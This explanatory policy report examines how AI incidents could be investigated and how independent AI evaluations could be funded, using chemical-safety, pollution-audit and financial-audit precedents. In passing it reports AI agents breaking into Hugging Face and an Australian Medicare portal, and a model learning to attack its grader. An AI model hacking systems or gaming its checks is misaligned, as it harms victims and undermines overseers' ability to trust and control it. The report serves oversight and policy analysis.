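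When Congress created the Chemical Safety Board (CSB), it expected the board's work to overlap with that of other agencies. The CSB has to coordinate with the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which protects workers, to limit duplication. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) leads if the accident involves transport. But the law requires the CSB to investigate when a chemical release kills or seriously injures a member of the public, even if other agencies are already investigating.

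In 2025, the White House proposed closing the Chemical Safety Board (CSB) in its budget for the following year. It argued that the CSB duplicated work that OSHA and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) could do, and that it recommended policies it had no authority to carry out. The White House thought this work belonged in agencies that could write and enforce rules. President Trump had also tried to abolish the CSB in his first term.

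Part of this criticism is fair. The CSB took six years to investigate the 2010 explosion of the Deepwater Horizon oil rig, finishing five years after a presidential commission had published its findings. Some of the delay came from a dispute over the CSB's authority. Transocean, which owned the rig, refused to comply fully with the CSB's subpoenas and argued that the agency had no power to investigate an accident at sea. An appeals court ruled for the CSB in 2014.

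Yet the CSB's late investigation found something the earlier ones had missed. Engineers already knew that the drill pipe had buckled inside the blowout preventer, the device meant to seal the well. The CSB worked out that a pressure difference had probably buckled the pipe within minutes of the blowout. This changed the lesson for other rigs, because the same pressure difference could recur even after a crew had apparently closed a well.

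Defenders of the CSB also point out that enforcement agencies ask a narrower question. OSHA mainly needs to know whether an employer broke a rule, whereas the CSB looks for causes even where no rule existed. After an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 workers in 2005, OSHA fined the company about $21 million. The CSB traced the accident to cost-cutting and a poor safety culture, and it criticised OSHA for carrying out too few thorough inspections of refineries. OSHA's own investigators would have found that criticism much harder to publish.

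Congress rejected the proposal and kept funding the Board for 2026, but it decides the funding again each year. The Board's annual budget of about $14 million would pay for roughly four weeks of OpenAI's record search.

The CSB also has a rule that reduces duplicate reports. A plant normally has eight hours to tell the CSB about a serious release. If it has already reported the release to the National Response Center, the federal hotline for spills, it can send the CSB the number of that report instead. AI authorities with different deadlines could likewise let a developer file one report and send its reference number to the others. They would first have to agree on which incidents must be reported.

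### An investigation board for AI

In 2016, the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman proposed a National Algorithms Safety Board, partly modelled on the NTSB. METR's proposal for root-cause investigations after the Hugging Face attack would have outsiders do similar work, but only if developers consent. A board with legal powers could start an investigation uninvited and choose its questions without the company's agreement.

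The United States tried something similar for hacking with the Cyber Safety Review Board, which the Department of Homeland Security set up in 2022. The board brought together officials and industry experts to examine major breaches, but it had no power to compel evidence. In January 2025 the department dismissed its members while they were investigating a Chinese campaign against American telephone companies. An AI board based on a president's order, as that one was, could disappear in the same way. The Chemical Safety Board has survived several attempts to close it, partly because Congress would have to pass a law or refuse to fund it.

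The people who could staff such a board lack either expertise or the legal power to demand evidence. Prosecutors and the FTC can demand it, but few of their staff could judge why a model had learned to attack a grader. METR and Redwood have that expertise but no right to enter a company. CAISI, the American testing institute, has technical staff and official status, but it works with developers by agreement. It might also have to investigate a model it had previously tested without finding a problem. Hugging Face could read its own logs but had no right to see OpenAI's.

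Party status would deal with several of these problems. The board could direct OpenAI's engineers, Hugging Face's security staff and outside specialists. An evaluator that had tested the model before the incident could explain its work without voting on the findings, and the victim would have a right to take part. Senator Chris Van Hollen has made a narrower request, that OpenAI give federal cybersecurity agencies immediate access to the information they need to assess its models (AP, *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on Hugging Face breach*, 2026).

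Giving one federal board priority would resolve fewer conflicts in AI than it does in aviation. The NTSB's priority covers only other federal agencies, so an AI board with the same powers could take precedence over the FTC but could not delay a lawsuit by California or override Congress or a foreign parliament. It could reduce duplicate demands from these bodies by giving each of them access to a verified set of records under suitable confidentiality rules.

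International incidents also need a rule for which country leads. Under the aviation treaty system, the country where a crash happens normally leads the investigation, and the countries that designed, built, registered and operated the aircraft can each send a representative. The leading country can also delegate all or part of the investigation to another. Under a similar rule, Australia would presumably have led the investigation of the Medicare break-in, since the portal was in Australia. But the agent ran on OpenAI's systems and OpenAI held nearly all the evidence, so Australia would have depended on an American body with the power to obtain it, and no such body exists.

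Australia's proposed regulator would enforce the standards, impose penalties and evaluate models. If it also investigated incidents, it could order a fix as soon as it found a fault, which neither the NTSB nor the CSB can do. But it would also have to judge accidents that its own rules had failed to prevent, as OSHA would have done at Texas City. Giving investigations to a separate unit within the regulator that could publish without the regulator's approval would reduce that conflict without the cost of a second agency.

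The committee also wants to avoid making every country repeat the same checks. According to Piper Alderman, it suggested that companies training models abroad could meet Australia's evaluation requirements through the network of AI safety institutes. Australia would then not have to send evaluators to San Francisco, but its protection would depend on how thorough the foreign evaluators had been. The regulator would therefore need to see their methods and the limits on their access before accepting their results.

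## Who should pay for independent checks, and how is the cost justified?

Illinois law will require outside checks from 2028, but someone still has to pay for them. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) quotes Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, who thinks the problem, "as always, is money". Since September 2026 the leading AI companies have promised to let in more outside evaluators, but nobody has settled how to fund them.

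### Why developers buy too few checks

A developer that pays for its own outside checks will probably buy fewer than the public needs, because some of the harm they prevent would fall on outsiders. Economists call this an externality. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, for example, Hugging Face had to investigate the attack and replace stolen credentials. Victims can sue to recover such costs, which gives developers more reason to look for faults. But a company can't pay for damage worth more than everything it owns, and the victims of a hack may never learn which model attacked them.

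Other people also benefit from the findings without paying for them. AISI says AI companies and governments are among those who gain from independent evaluations. OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its records, which is how it discovered break-ins by its own models, and it paid nothing for that warning. A company deciding whether to buy a test has little reason to consider what its rivals would learn from it.

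The developer also gains from a favourable result, so it may prefer a lenient evaluator. Brundage and colleagues warn that auditors who compete for contracts from the companies they check can end up "rubber stamping" those companies' claims, as they say happened in financial auditing before the 2008 crisis. Even honest auditors can favour a client without noticing. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) describes a worse case, in which Arthur Andersen earned millions in consulting fees from Enron, the energy company it audited, and ignored signs of fraud there.

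Readers need to know who paid for a test even if nobody has cheated. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reports that OpenAI helped pay for FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics test. The public learned this in December 2024, on the same day OpenAI announced that o3 had solved 25.2% of the problems. Earlier models had solved no more than 2%. A contract had barred Epoch AI, the research group that made the test, from disclosing the funding sooner, and OpenAI had already seen many of the problems and solutions. Epoch's lead mathematician believed the score was accurate but said Epoch couldn't vouch for the result until Epoch had tested o3 on problems OpenAI had not seen.

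### When does a second check pay for itself?

These arguments justify spending something on outside checks, but they don't show how much. A rough calculation helps, though all its inputs are illustrative.

Suppose a model has a 2% chance of a serious fault, and one check misses 30% of such faults. In the earlier example, where the same faults are hard for both checks to detect, adding a second check lowers the share missed to 13%. The second check catches the other 17%, so the chance that it catches a serious fault the first check missed is 0.34% (0.02 × 0.17). If it costs $1 million, it pays for itself when each such catch averts at least $294 million in harm ($1 million ÷ 0.0034).

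A complementary method, which finds easy what the first check finds hard, cuts joint misses to 5%. It catches a further 0.5% of all cases, so each catch needs to avert only $200 million. In general:

break-even harm = C ÷ (p × g × a)

C is the cost of the second check, p is the chance that the model has a serious fault, and g is the share of faults that only the second check catches. The last term, a, is the chance that someone acts on the finding in time, which was 100% in the examples above. The table shows how much harm each catch must avert if the second check costs $1 million and is the same kind as the first (g = 17%).

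| Chance of a serious fault | Someone always acts on the finding | Someone acts half the time | Someone acts one time in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | $1.2 billion | $2.4 billion | $11.8 billion |
| 2% | $294 million | $588 million | $2.9 billion |
| 10% | $59 million | $118 million | $588 million |

Using a complementary method lowers every figure in the table by about a third, while raising the chance that a bad result leads to action from one in ten to one in two lowers them by four-fifths. If a developer tends to ignore bad results, a funder might therefore achieve more by paying lawyers to negotiate a binding commitment to respond than by paying for a better test.

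The calculation also shows that a second check is easier to justify for faults that would cause more damage. If a fault would cause $1 billion in damage, roughly California's threshold for a catastrophe, the check pays for itself as long as the chance of such a fault is at least 0.6% and someone always acts on the findings. At $10 million in damage, the chance would have to be at least 59%.

Nobody knows the chance of a serious fault in a frontier model, and two sensible people could easily choose estimates that differ by a factor of ten. Their figures for the break-even harm would then also differ by a factor of ten, even if they agreed about everything else. Earlier checks of similar models could narrow the range, which is another reason to publish the checks that found nothing.

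A developer may decline to pay for a second check that would be worth the cost to society. Suppose each catch averts $1 billion in harm, of which the developer would have borne a tenth. The second check is then worth $3.4 million to society but only $340,000 to the developer. A developer that considered only its own losses would refuse to spend $1 million on it, even though the public would gain more than three times that amount.

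False alarms make the second check more expensive. At the false-alarm rates used earlier, the second check would raise an additional false alarm for about 4.7% of models. If each one delayed a release at a cost of $10 million, the break-even harm would rise from $294 million to about $431 million. But the formula leaves out any care that a developer takes because it expects a second check, so the true figure could be lower.

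### The case against making everyone pay

Compulsory checks would cover many models that are unlikely to have a serious fault, and the break-even harm is highest for those models. Brundage and colleagues, who favour auditing, accept that small start-ups might give up on a product if they couldn't manage even a light audit. They also worry that a surge in demand could encourage auditors to "churn out" poor work.

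Some researchers also doubt how much today's tests can find. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research says it is very difficult to make results informative outside a test's specific settings. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, thinks evaluations are becoming less accurate as systems grow more complex. If the second check caught only another 5% of faults instead of 17%, the break-even harm in the main example would rise to $1 billion.

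Compulsory funding also gives developers and evaluators a reason to shape the scheme for their own benefit. Large developers that paid most of a levy could demand a say in who received it, or support rules that smaller rivals couldn't afford to follow. Leicht points out that many prominent evaluators share funders with policy groups that campaign for compulsory evaluations, so those groups are in effect campaigning for their sister organisations' income. He also mentions Dan Hendrycks, who helped to draft SB 1047, a Californian AI safety bill, while involved with the commercial tester Gray Swan. Leicht says that this conflict of interest was eventually resolved but had arguably reduced political support for the bill.

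This is a good reason to separate the people who decide how much checking the law requires from the people paid to do it, though it doesn't make the evaluators' arguments wrong.

A second check may change no decision, and of the objections to paying for one, this is the hardest to answer with more money. If nobody will act on a finding, the check isn't worth its cost, however much harm the fault would do. But people other than the developer can act if they see the result. A hospital might decline to buy the model, or a regulator might restrict it. A government that pays for a check should therefore insist on publishing at least the main conclusion.

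### Gujarat's pollution auditors

The best evidence on changing how auditors are paid comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Plants likely to cause serious pollution had to choose and pay a private auditor, who measured their emissions and reported to the state regulator. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes a two-year experiment, run with the regulator, that randomly assigned about half of 473 plants to a reformed system.

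Plants in the reformed system could no longer choose their auditors. The researchers assigned auditors at random, and the auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool. Other technical staff revisited a random sample of plants and repeated the auditors' measurements. In the second year, auditors could also earn more by reporting accurately.

Under the old system, auditors reported that about 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, such as soot and dust, but the researchers' own measurements showed that about 59% did. Auditors in the reformed system were 80% less likely to report a reading as within the limit when it was above it. Plants in that system also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the usual spread between plants. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters.

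Auditors who worked under both systems at once reported more truthfully under the new one. This suggests that the new terms changed how auditors behaved, and didn't just attract more honest auditors.

The experiment can't show which of the new terms mattered most, because every plant in the reformed system got random assignment, central payment and repeat checks together. The accuracy bonus began a year later, but comparing the two years wouldn't separate its effect from that of anything else that changed between them.

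If the repeat checks caused most of the improvement in Gujarat, AI developers could keep hiring their own evaluators as long as somebody reran a random sample of the tests. If central payment caused most of it, rerunning the tests would help less while developers still paid the evaluators.

AI companies would also find the reform harder to copy. A second measurement of a chimney's smoke soon after the first should give a similar number, so a large difference suggests that the auditor was careless or lying. Two tests for deception can disagree because their settings differ, so whoever reruns a test would have to match the original settings closely. Gujarat had enough auditors to assign at random, while only a few organisations can test a frontier model for sabotage. Its regulator could order a polluting plant to close, so truthful reports had consequences that AI evaluations often lack.

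For *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), the same four economists had Gujarat's regulator double its inspections of some plants, but compliance rose only slightly. Officials had to choose plants for the extra inspections at random, and they found fewer extreme polluters than when they followed their own suspicions. For AI, this suggests using random reruns to keep evaluators honest, while letting investigators follow their suspicions when looking for dangerous models.

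### France's joint auditors

France has tried compulsory overlap on a much larger scale. Its law requires companies that publish group accounts to appoint at least two auditors from separate firms. The auditors divide the work, review each other's share and sign a single report. Neither firm repeats the whole audit, so most of the overlap is review.

The evidence that joint audits improve company accounts is weak. *Joint Audit: Issues and Challenges for Researchers and Policy-Makers* (Ratzinger-Sakel, Audousset-Coulier and colleagues, 2013) reviewed research on several countries and found limited evidence that they raise quality and some evidence that they cost more. *Are Joint Audits Associated with Higher Audit Fees?* (André, Broye and colleagues, 2016) compared large French companies with companies in Britain and Italy, where one auditor is enough. The French companies paid higher fees,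 with no clear sign of better accounts.

Researchers usually judge the quality of accounts by abnormal accruals, which are reported profits that a company's cash flow and ordinary business don't explain. Large ones may mean that managers have inflated the results. This crude measure could easily miss the benefit of preventing one enormous fraud every few years. Nearly all large French companies have two auditors, so researchers have to compare them with companies in other countries, where different laws may also affect fees and quality.

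The choice of audit firms seems to matter. *Assessing France's Joint Audit Requirement* (Francis, Richard and Vanstraelen, 2009) found fewer signs of inflated profits when one of the two auditors was among the four largest accounting firms, and fewer still when both were. This may be because better-run companies prefer large auditors. A theoretical paper, *Do Joint Audits Improve or Impair Audit Quality?* (Deng, Lu and colleagues, 2014), offers another possible explanation. It shows that when a large firm and a small one share an audit, one can leave work to the other, and the joint audit may then be worse than an audit by one firm.

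A French company pays both of its auditors, whereas Gujarat's reform stopped plants from choosing or paying theirs. Pollution audits and financial audits are too different for a strict comparison, but a government with little money for AI checks would probably do better to change who chooses and pays the first evaluator than to make developers hire a second one on the same terms.

### Who could pay for AI checks?

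| Who pays | Example | Main attraction | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer, through a fee | Anthropic and Accenture | Large sums, available quickly | The evaluator wants the contract renewed |
| The developer, through free credits only | METR's computing costs | The evaluator's wages don't depend on the developer | The developer can withdraw the credits |
| Donors | METR's other costs | No contract with the developer to protect | Donors may have a stake in AI companies |
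| Taxpayers | UK AISI | The public pays for findings that everyone can use | Budget cuts and political pressure |
| Developers together, through a levy | Proposed AI Assessment Fund | No company chooses its own evaluator | The largest contributors may control the fund |
| Insurers | Early boiler inspections in Germany | The insurer loses money if a check misses a fault | Insurers may refuse to cover the worst losses |

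Combining several of these funding sources makes evaluators of the same model less likely to make the same mistake, as using different methods does. An evaluator that depends on a developer's fees may be too lenient, while one that depends on public attention may be too harsh because, as Leicht notes, frightening results about what a model can do attract media coverage.

### Anthropic and Accenture

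Anthropic announced the largest of these arrangements on September 18, 2026. Its *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes a plan for Accenture, a consulting company, to place evaluators inside Anthropic. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will test models and safeguards and assess whether models behave as intended. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in capacity for this work. If Anthropic spreads its share evenly, it will spend at least $200 million a year, well over twice UK AISI's annual funding.

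More than 100 AI researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, signed a public letter about embedded evaluators the same day. AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* lists the minimum conditions they set: frontier AI companies should not own or govern an evaluator, and the evaluator should have no other significant commercial business with them and accept no payment or reward that depends on its findings.

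Accenture appears to fail the condition on commercial business. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Accenture and Anthropic have run a joint business group since announcing a partnership in December 2025. According to Research Live's *Accenture and Anthropic expand partnership to grow businesses’ AI adoption*, about 30,000 Accenture staff were to receive training through the group, including engineers who help clients use Claude. Accenture's evaluators could therefore hurt their company's sales if they found something seriously wrong with Claude. This conflict would remain even if somebody else paid for the evaluation.

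The signatories objected only to developer payments that depend on the findings. Nothing in Anthropic's announcement suggests that Accenture's fee depends on them. But an evaluator that expects to lose the next contract over a harsh report has much the same incentive, whatever the current contract says. Gujarat's auditors had the same problem when plants could choose somebody else the following year. A long contract that Anthropic couldn't cancel over an unwelcome finding would reduce the pressure.

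Anthropic says it is paying Accenture directly because the work is urgent and important, but that in the long term the money should come from pooled or government sources. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic, ACN To Invest $1B Each In Frontier AI Evaluation* reports that until then Anthropic plans to use different evaluators with different funding. Anthropic was also discussing a trial with METR, which METR would fund itself. In its proposals to governments, Anthropic argues that developers of the most capable models should be obliged to engage independent evaluators.

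There is a reasonable case for starting with Accenture. It is large enough to hire people quickly in a field short of specialists, and it depends less on any one client than a small non-profit would. It also knows how businesses use AI, which Anthropic gives as one of Accenture's strengths. The agreement isn't exclusive, so Anthropic can bring in other evaluators, and Accenture can evaluate other developers' models.

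Anthropic could test whether payment affects the results by having Accenture and METR check the same claim without seeing each other's findings. One disagreement would prove little because the two have different skills, but if Accenture missed problems that METR found on several claims, readers would have a reason to discount Accenture's favourable reports.

### Free credits and donors' shares

METR takes no money from AI companies or their executives, according to AFP, but developers give it free credits for their models. The credits don't pay staff wages, but without them METR would struggle to do an investigation as large as the Hugging Face one.

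A developer can still influence an evaluator that works without a fee. METR evaluated Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 under an unpaid agreement, and Tom's Guide reports that Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text.

METR's donors have also attracted criticism. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* describes a claim by the writer Kevin Bass that METR's money comes partly from foundations linked to Dustin Moskovitz, a Facebook co-founder whose wealth includes Anthropic shares. Protos did not verify the claim. It cites Forbes' estimate that a charitable body linked to Moskovitz holds up to 0.8% of Anthropic, which would be worth over $7 billion at the company's May 2026 valuation. Moskovitz says all the shares are in his foundation and bring him no personal benefit. Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, one of the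 funders Bass named, wrote that the organisation did not receive the shares.

Even if Bass is right about where the money comes from, he has not shown that it changed any of METR's findings. The conflict would also be less direct than Accenture's, because no part of METR earns money by selling Claude. But a foundation with billions of dollars in Anthropic shares would have less to give away if a damaging report lowered the share price, and METR's staff might know this. METR could answer much of the criticism by publishing its main donors' holdings in AI companies and limiting how much of its budget any one donor provides.

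Protos reports that METR announced $71 million in new funding commitments over six months, and doubles this to get an annual rate of $142 million. The annual rate is a poor guide to METR's budget, because donors don't make equal commitments every six months and often spread a gift over several years. The $71 million does suggest that philanthropy can support one large evaluator, though donors can change their minds. Koivula and Tlaie consider philanthropy too unpredictable to support a whole industry.

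### Taxes, levies and insurance

It makes sense to fund checks through taxes when their findings benefit everyone, and an institute funded this way has no commercial reason to please a developer. However, it needs the support of the politicians who set its budget, and that support can be precarious. The White House, for example, has tried to close the Chemical Safety Board.

A government can also pay for the design of a test and leave private companies to run it. In February 2025 the US AI Safety Institute, as CAISI was then called, chose Scale AI, a company that tests and supplies data for AI models, as its first independent evaluator. Scale AI's *Scale Selected as First Independent Evaluator for US AISI* argues that government testing facilities would be expensive and slow to build, a conclusion in which the company had an obvious interest. Under the agreement, a developer could take a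 test once and share the result with institutes around the world, which would reduce duplication. But sharing it with the American institute was optional, so an embarrassing result might never reach the officials who helped design the test.

With a levy, AI companies would pay for checks without choosing who does them. Koivula and Tlaie propose an AI Assessment Fund that would select and pay the evaluators. Each leading company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. In 2025, Koivula and Tlaie expected this to raise between $10 million and $50 million per company, similar to what large American companies pay for financial audits. Anthropic plans to spend at least four times as much, $200 million a year, on the Accenture partnership, though that money would also pay for training and other capacity.

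An independent non-profit would run the fund, with advice from industry and civil society. This would also ease competition-law concerns about rivals pooling their money. Koivula and Tlaie propose that evaluators move to a different company after a set period, as company auditors in Britain must. Rotation makes evaluators less attached to a client, but a new team has to learn the company's systems from scratch, which is a serious drawback when a few groups have most of the expertise.

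Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum could bring the founding members together and provide the initial funding. That would be quicker than waiting for a law, but a company could leave as soon as the fund chose an evaluator it disliked, and companies that never joined would still benefit from the published findings. A compulsory levy would prevent both problems, but a government would have to pass it.

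Insurers have a different reason to want accurate checks. An insurer that covers a developer's liabilities has to pay when an evaluator misses a fault, so Brundage and colleagues think insurers would be natural employers of auditors. German boiler insurance is a precedent. After a boiler explosion at a brewery killed one person in 1865, more than 20 business owners founded an association to inspect and insure boilers. It became the first of the TÜV inspection companies, which now check cars and medical devices.

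A fault in a popular AI model could harm thousands of customers at once, whereas boilers usually explode one at a time. Insurers may refuse to cover such losses or cap their payouts, which would leave them little reason to look for the worst faults. Brundage and colleagues want governments to decide quickly whether insurers may exclude AI risks from their policies. Koivula and Tlaie add that insurance will encourage careful testing only if the law makes developers liable for the harm their systems cause.

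Brundage and colleagues found so little evidence on these alternatives that they recommended more research instead of choosing one. Anthropic could provide some of that evidence without waiting for a law or an insurance market. If it put 5% of its planned $200 million a year into an independent fund, the fund would have $10 million a year, enough for ten checks at $1 million each. The fund could randomly sample Accenture's evaluations, choose other evaluators to repeat them, and publish how often the results differed.
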